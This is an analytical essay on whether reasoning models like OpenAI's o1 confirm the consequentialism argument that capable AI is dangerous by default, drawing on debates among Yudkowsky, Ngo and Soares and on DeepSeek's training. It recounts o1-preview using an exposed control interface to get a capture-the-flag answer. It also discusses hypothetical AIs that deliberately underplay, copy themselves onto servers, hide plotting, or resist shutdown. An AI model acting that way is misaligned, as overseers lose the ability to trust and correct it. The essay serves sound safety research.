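# Do reasoning models confirm the consequentialism argument? Proponent and critic readings

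## The argument, and what a reasoning model is

The consequentialism argument is one of the main arguments that highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) will be dangerous by default. According to the argument, an AI able to solve hard enough problems must choose its actions by their predicted results, and such a system will pursue its outcomes despite any obstacle, including people. Its best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that reasons at length in text before it answers. During a hacking exercise before the release, o1 found that a target machine had failed to start and got the answer in a way the testers had not planned. Yudkowsky and others read the episode as confirmation of the argument. Critics replied that the argument's defenders define "consequentialism"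 so loosely that any capable system qualifies, in which case the episode does not confirm the argument.

In ethics, consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, but in this dispute the word refers to a way of choosing actions. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* defines consequentialist reasoning as doing X because you forecast that X will lead to a preferred outcome Y. (Arbital was an online reference work, and Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on AI.) The preferred outcome need not be morally good, or good for anybody. A system that reasons this way has to predict the outcome of each option, rank the outcomes, and take the option whose outcome ranks highest. Because predictions are uncertain, a ranking is not strictly enough, and the system needs a number for each outcome, its utility, to weigh a probable small gain against an improbable large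 one.

A chess program that searches far ahead fits this definition, but only within chess. People do the same across domains. In Arbital's example, someone chooses a chess move to win a game and then a tournament, and uses the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk.

Arbital calls borderline cases pseudoconsequentialist. A program that has learned the video game Pong may repeat what won last time without any model of what happens when the paddle moves. Natural selection produced spiders' webs without predicting that they would catch flies. The difference shows when the environment changes. For example, natural selection shaped human genes in a world without birth control, and those genes did not adjust when humans invented it. Arbital still counts pseudoconsequentialism as enough for some of the safety problems, and finds the wider pattern in butterflies, rats in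 mazes and air conditioners. Those examples are a fair starting point for anyone who suspects that the concept is too broad.

### The argument in four steps

Proponents have put the argument in many forms. Most of them share these steps:

1. Solving hard enough problems requires search over consequences.
2. Training an AI on hard problems therefore produces such search, whether or not anyone designs it in.
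3. The search drives toward its outcomes past obstacles that nobody foresaw.
4. The outcomes will not be the ones the developers intended, and people who interfere become obstacles.

Search means generating candidate steps, judging where they lead, and keeping, revising or dropping them.

The boldest version of step 1 is in MIRI's *The Problem*, a summary of the institute's position, which says that solving problems over a long time horizon and goal-oriented behaviour are "essentially the same thing". It argues that to finish a long and complex task, an AI must be good at anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, and must also be disposed to carry on when a plan fails. Arbital suggests only that a machine might need to be consequentialist in some internal respects to be useful enough. The difference matters because if solving long problems simply is pursuing goals, step 1 is close to true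 by definition and a model's success cannot support it. Experiments can bear on step 1 if search is instead a means that might turn out to be unnecessary.

Proponents are also vague about how hard "hard enough" is. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, which makes a similar argument, is about AIs that do novel science worth years of human labour, far beyond anything o1 could do.

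Step 2 rests largely on an analogy with natural selection, which has no foresight but selected so hard for reproduction that it eventually produced humans, who plan. The worry on Arbital is that optimising a machine hard enough would likewise select designs that contain consequentialist reasoning, because some of the most effective designs do. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares give a plainer reason in *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that once developers adjust a model according to how well it succeeds at tasks, its outputs stop being pure predictions and acquire "a quality of steering".

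For step 3, MIRI cites Stockfish, the leading chess program, which changes its plan at once when it meets an obstacle but never stops trying to win, whatever the opponent does. Soares calls this "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, meaning that the system reliably returns to a target, whatever happens inside it. Arbital lists two consequences for safety. The system may find an action nobody thought of that leads to an outcome it prefers, and if its designers block one route, the next-best route is often very similar. MIRI already cites o1 here, as a model that "acts more tenaciously than previous models".

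Step 4 makes two claims. The first is that the outcomes will be the wrong ones. Soares argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that a system can behave as a training target demands without wanting that target in particular. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and pursuing these led to reproductive success until contraception became available. The second claim is that people get in the way. MIRI writes that if an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person who blocks the path is an obstacle in the same way a wall is, and so is an attempt to change the goal or switch the AI off.

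Behind that second claim lies instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to favour the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement in 2012, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes it apart into claims of rising strength:

- *Goal realization*: certain means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
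- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue those means.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would serve many of his goals, but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So the first claim does not establish the second, let alone the third. A defender can answer that developers do not know how to instil such competing values. MIRI argues this at length, on the grounds that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes. Thorstad's counter-evidence is that GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, declined to give everyone tumours for the sake of research. This is weak evidence, since a model may not do what it says it would.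 But his logical point still holds, because getting from "useful for the goal" to "pursued at human expense" requires a further premise about what else the agent values.

Experiments on reasoning models can test some of these steps better than others. Step 2 is the easiest to test, because researchers can reward a model for right answers alone and check whether search appears. They can also test step 3 by giving a model a task, breaking something, and observing what it does. Step 1 is harder to test, because "requires" is a claim about what systems without search cannot do, and a model that succeeds by searching does not establish it. Comparisons with models that search less can at most support it. Step 4 is the hardest to test, because in most tests the prompt supplies the goal. In the discussion of *gpt o1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that if testers give a model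 a goal and tell it not to accept correction, and it then refuses correction, the problem is the prompt.

### How a reasoning model learns

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. It begins as an ordinary language model, which learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model by rewarding some of its outputs more than others.

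OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed much more about its own reasoning model, so *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) is the better guide. The simplest case is an experimental version called R1-Zero. At each training step, DeepSeek gave the model 32 questions, mostly ones that a program can mark, such as mathematics with a definite answer or code that must pass tests. For each question, the model wrote 16 separate chains of thought, each ending in an answer. DeepSeek then used a set of rules to score each response on whether the answer was correct and the format was as required, but not on the quality of the reasoning.

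Each chain then received a score, its *advantage*, relative to the other chains for the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Ignoring format points, if 4 of the 16 chains reach the right answer and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful chain then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each failed one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the successful chains more probable and those of the failed chains less probable, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once. If only one chain in 16 succeeds, its advantage rises to about 3.87, so the update reinforces a rare success more strongly. If none succeeds, every chain has the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

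Over 10,400 such steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains also grew much longer, although the training did not reward length. At one stage the word "wait" suddenly became more common, and in one chain about nested square roots the model stopped partway through its algebra, wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and returned to the original equation.

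A number puzzle called Countdown shows what such a chain does. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, give the instance of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the player must use every number once. A chain might run like this:

> 25 + 3 + 4 = 32. That hits the target, but it leaves out the 30, so it fails. If I start from the 30 instead, 30 + 4 = 34, and 34 − 3 = 31. I still have to use the 25, and this isn't getting any closer, so I'll go back. 32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers have to make 8. 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8. So (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32, which uses every number.

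The chain checks a result against the rules, abandons a route, and works backwards from the target to an intermediate goal. Gandhi and colleagues call these behaviours verification, backtracking, backward chaining and subgoal setting. The reward depends only on the final expression, so a chain that reached it by luck would earn the same reward. Training therefore favours backtracking only to the extent that chains that backtrack succeed more often.

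That makes it possible to test whether the habits improve accuracy. Gandhi and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Qwen, which had shown more of the four habits before training, reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama reached about 30%. Llama caught up when the researchers fine-tuned it before this training on sample chains that displayed the habits, even when every chain ended in a wrong answer. When the sample chains were equally long but contained only filler text, Llama stayed at 30–35%.

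The filler result gives step 1 some support, though only on one puzzle and with small models: searching helped, and extra room to write did not. The evidence for step 2 is mixed. Untuned Llama trained on the same problems and hardly developed the habits, since reinforcement learning can only amplify what already appears in successful chains. DeepSeek likewise got no meaningful gains from its smaller models and had to move to larger ones. When Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama samples of all four habits, training strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened backward chaining, which Arbital singles out as a way of doing consequentialist reasoning. Backward chaining did survive when the samples paired it with backtracking alone. Rewarding a model for solving hard problems can therefore produce search, but the result depends a good deal on the model's capabilities and habits before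 training.

Companies also train the models they release with more than a reward for correct answers, so that reward alone cannot explain how a released model behaves. DeepSeek trained R1 itself on example chains of reasoning in a conversational style and added rewards for helpful and harmless responses. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models in general still undergo a large amount of training on human preferences.

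OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that through reinforcement learning, o1 "learns to try a different approach when the current one isn't working". It averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes four training schemes consistent with the announcement. A commenter there warned against relying on single sentences from marketing material. Another pointed to OpenAI's published sample chains, in which o1 repeatedly writes "Alternatively" and tries something else while working on a cipher. Those samples may be hand-picked, but they show o1 changing its approach.

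### Search in text and search by program

AI researchers had a more literal kind of search long before reasoning models. In an explicit tree search, a program written by engineers holds a set of partial solutions, obtains several continuations of each, scores them with an evaluation function, keeps the best few and repeats. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) writes one round as

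F(t+1) = TopB(Expand(F(t)); V)

where F(t) is the set of partial solutions at depth t, V the evaluation function and B the number kept. The model supplies the candidate steps, and the program decides which to extend and when to go back.

DeepSeek tried this for R1, using Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, but abandoned it. Text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, so DeepSeek capped how far each branch could extend, which left the model stuck in mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also struggled to train an evaluation function good enough to guide every step. Others have since made the combination work. *DeepSearch* (2025), for example, builds such a tree into training, in pieces of 256 tokens and up to about 64 levels deep. But R1 answers questions without a tree search program, and according to *o1 a technical primer*, the leading theory is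 that o1 does too. One network writes each candidate step, the assessment of it and any decision to turn back, in a single stream of text.

An engineer can open a tree-search program's code and find the evaluation function, which defines what the program is searching for. A chain of thought has no such component, so anyone who calls it consequentialist is going by how the text reads. OpenAI (2024), in its safety report on o1, calls it an open research question whether chains of thought accurately reflect a model's thinking.

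Models can also search without showing it in their text. Late in its training on Countdown, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "too high" and tried one solution after another until one worked. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied a model that writes no chain of thought and reasons in internal numerical states. They decoded its leading answer at every step of multiple-choice questions and found that it spread probability across several answers, settled on one, and then abandoned it in 32% of cases, usually for the better. Counting the "waits" in a transcript can therefore miss search that took place, as well as include search that the model's answer never depended on.

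## What the argument's defenders predicted before reasoning models

OpenAI's o1 can confirm the consequentialism argument only if the argument's defenders said beforehand what such a model would or would not do. Much of the record of their predictions dates from September 2021, when Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI safety researcher, debated the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) in long text chats moderated by Soares. The language model they argued about was OpenAI's GPT-3, and no company had yet released a reasoning model.

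The defenders made predictions about what AI systems would be able to do, how persistently they would pursue a target, and whether the target would be the intended one. A model's behavior can confirm a prediction about one of these without settling the others.

### Deep and shallow problem-solving

Ngo hoped that an AI might understand the world much better than people do while being far less agentic, meaning it would lack large goals and the ability to pursue them over long periods. Such a system could help with alignment before anyone built a dangerous one. He counted GPT-3 as some evidence for this, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without behaving much like an agent.

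Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 ran on "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns". Shallow patterns handle cases close to the training data, while deep ones carry over to problems that look unrelated, as when people proved theorems using abilities that had served for chipping handaxes and dealing with other humans. He argued that hard problems break into many subproblems, and that training will probably find one set of patterns that solves them all before it finds a separate solution for each. For example, the first good driver of red cars that training finds will also be able to drive blue ones, even though someone could in principle build a system that couldn't. By the same reasoning, an AI that can design nanotechnology will by default be good at understanding and manipulating people.

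When Ngo described a system with only a shallow grasp of cause and effect, Yudkowsky suggested testing it on an example slightly outside its training data, where he expected it to fail. He would have liked to say that a future model might learn 27 × 18 and still be unable to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. But he admitted that those two skills were close together, as Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown. It is unclear which side this helps, because Codex may have been less shallow than he had supposed, or skills may overlap as readily as the red-car example implies.

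On capability, Yudkowsky suspected that "Stack More Layers alone", his name for scaling up GPT-3's kind of training, would not lead to true artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was partly because nobody could run GPT-3 at a greater search depth, as one can with MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans by looking ahead. He expected the dangerous system to have an adjustable search depth of that kind. This is the closest he came in 2021 to anticipating reasoning models, which can write for longer when a question is hard. But he declined to say in print what he thought was missing, so crediting him with predicting them would be generous. He also thought that a mathematician built along GPT-3's lines would need an outer framework to direct its search, like that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. DeepSeek's R1 achieved its mathematics scores without such a framework. In a later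 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3's abilities were some evidence for the outlook of Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic. He thought Amodei's outlook was close to that of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

Yudkowsky made an exception for mathematics because he thought a theorem-prover could plausibly be superhuman without being agentic. His view did not rule out a shallow system that proved the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by memorising many proof patterns and searching very deeply. On his account, therefore, R1-Zero's rising AIME scores are not evidence that the dangerous kind of thinking had arrived. He considered science riskier because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and look for experiments that distinguish between them.

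### Why the danger was supposed to lie in the plan

Ngo then tried separating planning from acting. An AI that only wrote plans for people to read, or planned only for hypothetical situations, would reason about consequences without choosing its own actions to bring them about.

Yudkowsky answered that a planner without consequentialism made as little sense as "nonwet water". He thought the consequentialism was in the work of planning, whatever did that work. To illustrate this without a mind, he imagined a faulty time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no desires, but if killing its operators leads to more paperclips, its outputs will kill them.

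In his notes on the debate, Soares illustrated the point with a company-founding plan that would succeed almost every time anyone carried it out. To be that reliable, the plan must include ways of spotting and dealing with competitors, and Soares found such a plan scary regardless of its source. He compared such plans to lasers because their parts reinforce one another. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples and then two apples for four oranges has parts that work against each other. As Soares understood Yudkowsky, a plan works only to the extent that it avoids this, which amounts to acting on consistent preferences. A laser aimed at a distant target has to correct for fog and mirrors. People who switch the AI off or change its goal disturb the plan in much the same way, and developers want the plan not to correct for them.

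Ngo accepted much of this for extremely capable systems. He was more interested in the earliest AIs that can do research beyond human ability, and asked whether training could get one to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky said that an AI designing nanosystems would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time on how to kill the operators. He conceded that a planner confined to hypothetical situations would be noticeably less dangerous, if anyone could build it, but said that a single line of code could give it the real world as its next hypothetical.

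Because the argument places consequentialism in the work, it does not need machines to have inner desires. This also makes the argument harder to test. If every plan that works is consequentialist, an experimenter learns nothing more about a model by finding that its plans work. The experimenter would have to look at how the model responds when someone interferes.

Ngo's other doubts were about training. Humans evolved where they had to survive and compete, and the genome is too small to pass on what parents know, so every child has to learn it again. A network trained to answer questions faces neither pressure. He imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days that lost track of what it was doing when run for a week or a month, because nobody had trained its long-term memory. Yudkowsky recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens,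 had worked on passages of about 4,000, and said he would not be surprised if a model could handle a hundredfold increase. Ngo would have been a little surprised. This was one of their few disagreements about something a researcher could measure.

Ngo also said he would have been "significantly less optimistic" if language models could not do reasoning tasks until developers had trained them in complex reinforcement-learning environments. Reasoning models meet this condition only in part. Developers trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, but mostly on exam-style questions, and they started from a text-trained model that already solved some AIME problems.

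More broadly, Ngo complained that Yudkowsky relied too heavily on one very general abstraction, as he had earlier with recursive self-improvement (an AI redesigning itself to become more capable). Yudkowsky agreed that capabilities had grown a great deal without self-improvement, and that this was a surprise, but thought Ngo was failing to grasp the abstraction. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written later that month, began from chess and other "grand challenges" that AIs had met while being far less general than people had thought necessary.

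### How firm the predictions were

Yudkowsky hedged more in these conversations than the usual summaries of the argument suggest. When Ngo paraphrased him as saying that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks "will need to" search in a general and flexible way, Yudkowsky objected that very little is necessary across all possible designs. His claim was about what the first AGIs would be like by default, so a single well-behaved system would not refute it. This claim is weaker than the first step of the argument as proponents usually put it, and much weaker than MIRI's later version of that step.

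He was firmest about systems far beyond those of the time. Comments from the same month, published by Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky, include his exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work. He told Tallinn his "strong prediction" was that AIs well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would rapidly improve themselves into superintelligence. He was less sure the further an AI fell below that level. He told Ngo that less than five years, say, would separate roughly human-level AGI from an AGI that would destroy the world if someone turned it up. People can disagree about when roughly human-level AGI arrives, and therefore about when the five years begin.

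The exchange with Tallinn also contains Yudkowsky's most concrete prediction about misaligned goals. He gave better than even odds that an AI would realise it would gain by taking over before it realised it should hide this. Its operators would then see it plotting, and later see the plotting stop, which they would probably take for success. He warned that an AI might reach the same end by another path.

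### What Yudkowsky told Scott Alexander

In the transcript of a 2022 conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky called GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, "far less consequentialist than a human". This puzzled Alexander, because GPT-2's very consistent imitation of text looked like a goal. Yudkowsky answered that a blender can be very good at blending apples without having the goal of blending them. He would begin to suspect it of consequentialism if it spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, burned its way to wherever the apples were and blended them, and did this in several different houses. Reaching the same end from different starting points is very improbable unless something is steering toward it.

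In 2022, Yudkowsky's concept excluded at least one impressive system. But he excluded it partly because of a guess about how it worked, and he added that nobody knew what went on inside GPT-2.

He rated AlphaGo and its relatives as more consequentialist than people are most of the time, because tree search does so much of their work, but only within a narrow domain. Asked what AlphaGo lacked, he described a Go system that would be more of a consequentialist:

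- it plays below its strength, without anyone having trained it to, so that people keep playing and it wins more games in total;
- it copies itself onto poorly defended servers, again without such training, to play and win more games;
- it rewrites parts of its own code and checks whether the new version wins more often.

Yudkowsky offered these as marks of a more dangerous system. An observer could recognise any of them, but he did not predict when such a system would appear.

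Yudkowsky also expected misaligned goals only under some conditions. When Alexander asked about an AI trained to play Minecraft, Yudkowsky thought DeepMind could build one whose plans matched the rewarded achievements fairly well, because training would expose and remove anything in the system that worked against them. He expected problems when developers could not specify everything they wanted in the reward, or had to use the system in situations where they could not train it. Good behavior in tests that resemble a model's training is therefore consistent with his argument.

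### Curing cancer and winning at chess

The 2021 debate left some sympathetic readers, including the LessWrong writer Raemon, unsure what Ngo was supposed to have missed. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon (2022) reconstructed a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, paraphrasing Wentworth's words.

Wentworth asks Raemon to imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most plans near the top involve consequentialist reasoning and gathering resources, and most ways of gathering resources are bad for people. This is because consequentialism takes few bits to specify and human values take a great many, and every extra bit halves the share of plans that fit. If, for illustration, sparing what people care about took only 20 more bits, about one plan in a million would do so. This is true before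 any agent chooses a plan, so an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, would face the same list. The people checking its answers would have to read and recognise many deadly plans before they reached a good one. According to Wentworth, the danger lies in the difficulty of the search, though people look for it in the AI that makes the decisions.

An AI trained on human writing and human ratings does not pick at random from all possible plans, so counting the possible plans is less decisive than it looks. Raemon considers training the oracle to give only reasonable-seeming plans, and worries that it would then give harmful plans that look reasonable. That could happen, but the count does not establish how often it would.

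In the comments, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" throughout the argument with other tasks: beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics), and taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same structure each time, but its conclusion is plainly false for chess, since programs beat grandmasters without acquiring power over anybody. Ngo thought the conclusion was very probably false for the poem, guessed that it was false for the Riemann hypothesis, and was willing to grant it for the galaxy. The argument's structure therefore doesn't show whether the conclusion holds for curing cancer.

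One commenter proposed drawing the line by both a task's difficulty and its isolation from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated, proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, and founding a billion-dollar company is hard and not isolated. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another commenter admitted that nobody knows the threshold.

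Others defended the argument even for chess, saying that an oracle looking for the plan most likely to win might advise its user to ask the opposing grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, hinting at knowledge of an affair. Ngo answered that a highly agentic AI will do undesirable things when given almost any task, but that this is very little evidence about whether the first AI able to do the task has to be highly agentic. He seems right, since the program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 without any information about anyone's private life.

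The most developed reply came from a commenter who argued that the world is too unpredictable for a complete plan. A research programme branches with every experimental result, and somebody has to interpret each result before choosing the next experiment. An oracle asked for a plan would therefore fail to find one, run out of memory or time, return a plan that involves running some reasoner as events unfold, or ask for observations and give one step at a time. In the last two cases, people still have to align something that reasons in real time. When pressed, the commenter allowed that a cure for cancer might not need any of this if enough fast trial and error would find it. This narrowed the claim from hard problems in general to problems that force a system to keep replanning.

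### Soares on wanting

Soares took up the narrower claim in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, posted on 24 November 2023, about ten months before o1. He was answering people who had noticed that language models did not seem to want much, and who asked when others would revise their earlier predictions of agents.

Soares used a behaviourist definition, under which an AI wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about "across a wide array of starting setups and despite a wide variety of obstacles". The AIs of 2023 did badly at long-horizon tasks, such as novel large-scale engineering projects or a long series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. They also showed little behaviour that looked like wanting. Soares claimed that these were "more-or-less the same fact", because a system that turns to a new target at each obstacle will not reliably finish a long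 project. He wrote that it would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise, if an AI began to succeed at such tasks without showing more of this wanting behaviour. He treated long-horizon ability and wanting as matters of degree, and counted chess programs as having some of each.

Soares called the connection between succeeding at long tasks and wanting the outcome almost tautological. If an AI manages the building of a bridge for two years despite floods, strikes and late steel deliveries, then by his definition it has gone a long way towards wanting the bridge, and its success is most of the evidence for that. Christiano challenged this definition in reply. Still, an AI could finish the bridge without wanting it in Soares's sense. Its human colleagues might have dealt with every obstacle, and it might fail on the next bridge, when different things went wrong. Soares's claim rules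 out an AI that succeeds at long tasks reliably and without such help, yet does not return to its target when experimenters put new obstacles in its way.

Soares then separately claimed, with what he admitted was "even less argument", that an AI need not pursue the target its developers trained it on. He thought its actual goal was very unlikely to be exactly what the programmers intended, and expected it to be a tangle of things that had correlated with success in training.

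The first claim can be true without the second. A model that persists until it finishes whatever task its user sets would be evidence that ability and wanting are connected, but it wouldn't show whether training gives AIs the wrong goals. A later reviewer of the post objected, much as Thorstad does, that another want, such as wanting to act with integrity, could outweigh the distant goal. Soares does not discuss that possibility.

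### The predictions side by side

None of these statements includes a date, and critics have since asked the argument's defenders for bets with dates. In the table, a statement "forbids" an observation that would count against it.

| Subject | Statement | Date | What it forbids | Task, threshold or date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Ngo and Yudkowsky: Yudkowsky suspects that scaling up GPT-3's kind of training will not produce true AGI | September 2021 | True AGI from that training alone | Threshold of "true AGI", undefined |
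| Capability | Ngo and Yudkowsky: Yudkowsky allows that a theorem-prover could be superhuman without being agentic | September 2021 | Nothing | Task: formal proofs |
| Capability | Ngo and Yudkowsky: Yudkowsky expects a short gap between roughly human-level AGI and AGI able to destroy the world | September 2021 | A long period of roughly human-level AGI | Under five years, from an undefined start |
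| Capability | Bensinger and colleagues: Yudkowsky predicts that AIs well above von Neumann's level will improve themselves into superintelligence | September 2021 | Such an AI levelling off | Threshold far above the AIs of the time |
| Tenacity | Ngo and Yudkowsky: Soares argues that plans able to steer history correct for interference | September 2021 | A plan that succeeds on that scale and that small disturbances can derail | Threshold of steering history, no date |
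| Tenacity | Alexander and Yudkowsky: Yudkowsky lists the marks of a more consequentialist Go system | 2022 | Nothing, since he does not predict that one will appear | Specific behaviours, no date |
| Tenacity | *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*: success at long tasks comes with behaviourist wanting | November 2023 | Reliable success at long tasks by an AI that does not return to its target | Example tasks, no threshold or date |
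| Misaligned goals | *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*: Wentworth, in paraphrase, holds that most workable plans for hard tasks are hostile to human values | 2022 | An oracle whose workable plans are mostly harmless without special effort | Task: curing cancer; no threshold |
| Misaligned goals | Bensinger and colleagues: Yudkowsky thinks an AI will probably plot visibly before it learns to hide | September 2021 | Little, at odds only better than even | An order of events, no date |
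| Misaligned goals | *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*: the AI's target is very unlikely to be exactly the intended one | November 2023 | AIs that succeed at long tasks and regularly have exactly the intended goal | None |

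## Yudkowsky's case that o1 confirmed the argument

### The capture-the-flag episode

Yudkowsky's case that o1 confirmed the argument rests on one attempt at one hacking exercise, and it concerns tenacity more than capability or misaligned goals. OpenAI described the attempt in its September 2024 safety report on o1-preview, the early version of o1. The exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, a hacking-competition puzzle in which the contestant breaks into a deliberately insecure system to recover a hidden piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI gave its models more than a hundred of these challenges, with ordinary hacking tools and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt.

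In this challenge the model had to find and exploit a flaw in software on another machine, but a bug in OpenAI's test system had kept that machine from starting. When the model could not connect, it scanned the network to check for a possible fault. The scan did not find the target, but it did find the control interface of the program that ran the test machines, which a configuration error had left open. The model used this interface to list the machines, identify the broken one and briefly try to diagnose the problem. When it could not repair the machine, it started a new copy with an instruction to print the flag, and read the flag from the log.

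OpenAI called this behaviour "benign" and within the range of systems administration and troubleshooting it expects of its models. It also wrote that the example reflects "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", because the model found its goal impossible, gathered more resources (access to the host computer), and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way. Yudkowsky quoted OpenAI's account of the episode at length but left out both of these comments.

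The two halves are compatible because the episode is a mild instance of instrumental convergence. A technician who restarts a downed server from the control panel also uses access as a means to an end, and nobody minds because that is the job. OpenAI added that it did not rely on the separation between the test machines and the host for security, so the model did not get past any barrier that OpenAI was counting on to contain it. The episode also involved only one agent with one goal, while instrumental convergence is a claim about what agents with very different goals have in common.

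Other findings in the same report make o1-preview look less tenacious. OpenAI observed that its agents "sometimes fail to pivot to a different strategy" when their first one fails. Given twelve attempts at each challenge, the safety-trained version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of those at high-school level, none at university level and 2.5% at professional level. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, found that the model struggled to use tools and respond to feedback from its environment in a simple agent set-up. The model that got the flag was a "pre-mitigation" version, which lacked the released version's extra safety training. But OpenAI did see more behaviour of this kind than with GPT-4o, and thought better reasoning had contributed to the increase.

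OpenAI classed the episode as reward hacking, also called specification gaming, which means satisfying a task's literal requirements in a way its designers did not intend. It reported that most of the solutions o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini found were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. In one case, the organisers had built a challenge around an advanced programming technique, but a simple one was enough. Yudkowsky says an AI is "going hard" when it pursues a goal tenaciously and by unusual routes instead of giving up. An unusual route that means less work, as a shortcut can, hardly fits that description. The broken challenge fits it better, since the ordinary route was closed and the model kept working.

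### From rewarded chains to going hard

Yudkowsky made his argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay he posted on Twitter in September 2024 and a colleague copied to LessWrong. It responds to a claim he attributes to people who favour faster AI development, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. By his figures, an AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sunlight it could collect if it left a gap for Earth. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, which is the same fraction of his $170 billion and which Arnault would not give you just because you asked. Yudkowsky notes that his reasoning assumes at least one superintelligence will pursue its goals hard enough to take all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts,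 and he cites o1 to defend that assumption.

His argument has five steps:

1. OpenAI trained o1 on difficult questions and reinforced the chains of thought that ended in correct answers.
2. This taught o1 to reflect, notice errors, backtrack, judge how it was doing and look for other routes.
3. Those habits are components of going hard, just as an organisation that constantly checks its work goes harder than one whose staff put in their eight hours and go home.
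4. There is therefore no "equally-simple" version of o1 that answers difficult questions by trying, reflecting and trying again, yet gives up when its target fails to start.
5. Training AIs on harder and harder problems makes them go harder by default, and companies will keep doing it because an AI that cannot solve hard problems is not the most profitable one.

The first two steps are well supported because they match what OpenAI and DeepSeek reported about training, although the result depends on the starting model.

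Step 3 is weaker than it looks, because a model also needs to check for errors and judge progress to notice that a task is broken and report it. These habits explain how o1-preview could find another way to the flag, but not why it did so instead of telling the testers that their machine was down. The training reward may explain that choice. If OpenAI's training resembled DeepSeek's, a chain of reasoning that ended by calling the question faulty scored no better than a wrong answer, so the model had little chance to learn when to stop. This explanation makes Yudkowsky's view of the default plausible, but it attributes the model's tenacity to what developers chose to reward, whereas he writes that "it's all just general intelligence at work".

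For step 4, Yudkowsky relies on an analogy with the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish contests every pawn because it is very good at steering games toward wins for its own side, although nothing in it resembles human passion. One can imagine a version that gives up a pawn or two once a win is certain, but Yudkowsky says it would be no simpler to build, because the general search already leads the program to contest every pawn and somebody would have to add the exception.

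"Equally simple" has a less clear meaning for a neural network than for a program whose parts an engineer can list, because training can change a network's disposition without adding any parts. The most natural reading is that training produces the persistent o1 first, and that developers have to apply extra pressure to get a restrained one. Researchers could test this version of the claim by measuring how much extra training a restrained o1 needs and how much ability it loses.

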